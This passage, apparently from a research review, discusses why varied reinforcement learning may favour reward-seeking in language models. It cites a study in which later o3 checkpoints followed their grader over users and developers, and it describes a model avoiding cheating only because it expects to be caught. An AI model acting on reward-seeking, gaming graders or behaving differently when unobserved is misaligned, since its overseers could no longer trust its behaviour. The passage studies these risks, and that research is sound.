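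In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly.

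Training on many tasks can favor reasoning about the reward over tricks that each work on only one task. Suppose a model is initially 1,000 times as likely to use a trick specific to the current task as to reason about the reward. Both strategies work equally well, and every update on a task where a strategy works multiplies its weight by 1.02. After 1,000 updates on one task, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. If the same number of updates is split equally among ten tasks, each trick is reinforced by only 100 of them, while reasoning about the reward is reinforced by all 1,000. The model is then about 55,000 times as likely to reason about the reward as to use the trick for the current task.

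*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates, and the boundary roughly follows a power law. This result supports the reasoning but is not evidence about language models, whose strategies may share weights, differ in difficulty or never arise.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) reports that van der Weij and colleagues verified their framework on several training pipelines and models. It is easier to verify that a decomposition accounts for changes in a trait than to confirm the prediction about environment variety. A direct test would change only the number of environments, keep compute and the number of updates fixed, and measure reward-seeking.

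Existing studies of reward-seeking vary the amount of training instead. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions acted more in line with the grader. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's less varied training could explain the different result, but so could many other differences between the models.

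Behavior alone may not settle the matter either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model might refuse to cheat on a programming test because it expects the grader to notice. It would then behave as intended, but for a reason that no longer applies when nobody is checking. This possibility is the strongest reason to measure what happens inside a model, but it also leaves researchers with the least independent evidence for checking their measurements.

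### What curvature, width and scaling say about goals

The theories with the best experimental record predict quantities such as sharpness, good learning rates and total loss. None of them contains a quantity that represents a goal, and it would be hard to add one by making the theories more precise.

The central flow, which describes the average path of training at the edge of stability, comes closest to being a tool for alignment because it also predicts a network's outputs on individual examples. In principle, a researcher could use it to predict the network's response to an example on which a safe and an unsafe model would differ. But calculating the flow takes more computation than training does, so it would be more efficient to train the network and look at its response.

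Scaling laws can forecast loss before a large run, but dangerous behavior may hardly affect the loss. If a model behaves badly on one token in a million, and its loss on that token is 5 nats higher than it should be, the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats. The 0.05 gap in the μP experiment with GPT-3 was 10,000 times larger. In the bracket task, the two rules had the same training loss.

Reinforcement learning is also predictable in some respects. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports regularities across 13 models and 10 algorithms that make it possible to extrapolate the final weight update from an early part of training. This sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of reasoning performance. An accurate forecast of the weights would in principle also contain the model's goals, but researchers would still have to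 identify them. LawrenceC objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of working out which algorithm a particular network has learned, and the same objection applies here.

Theories of width could make a more modest contribution. If μP keeps feature learning similar as networks get wider, researchers might be able to study how a goal forms in a small model and expect much the same in a large one. The μP experiments compared losses and learning rates, but did not test whether width affects which solution a network learns when several fit the data equally well. Researchers could start with the bracket task, which takes little compute, by training many networks at each of several widths and checking whether the share that learns the nesting rule stays the same. It might not, because in the original experiments that share depended on the network's architecture, regularization and random initial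 weights.
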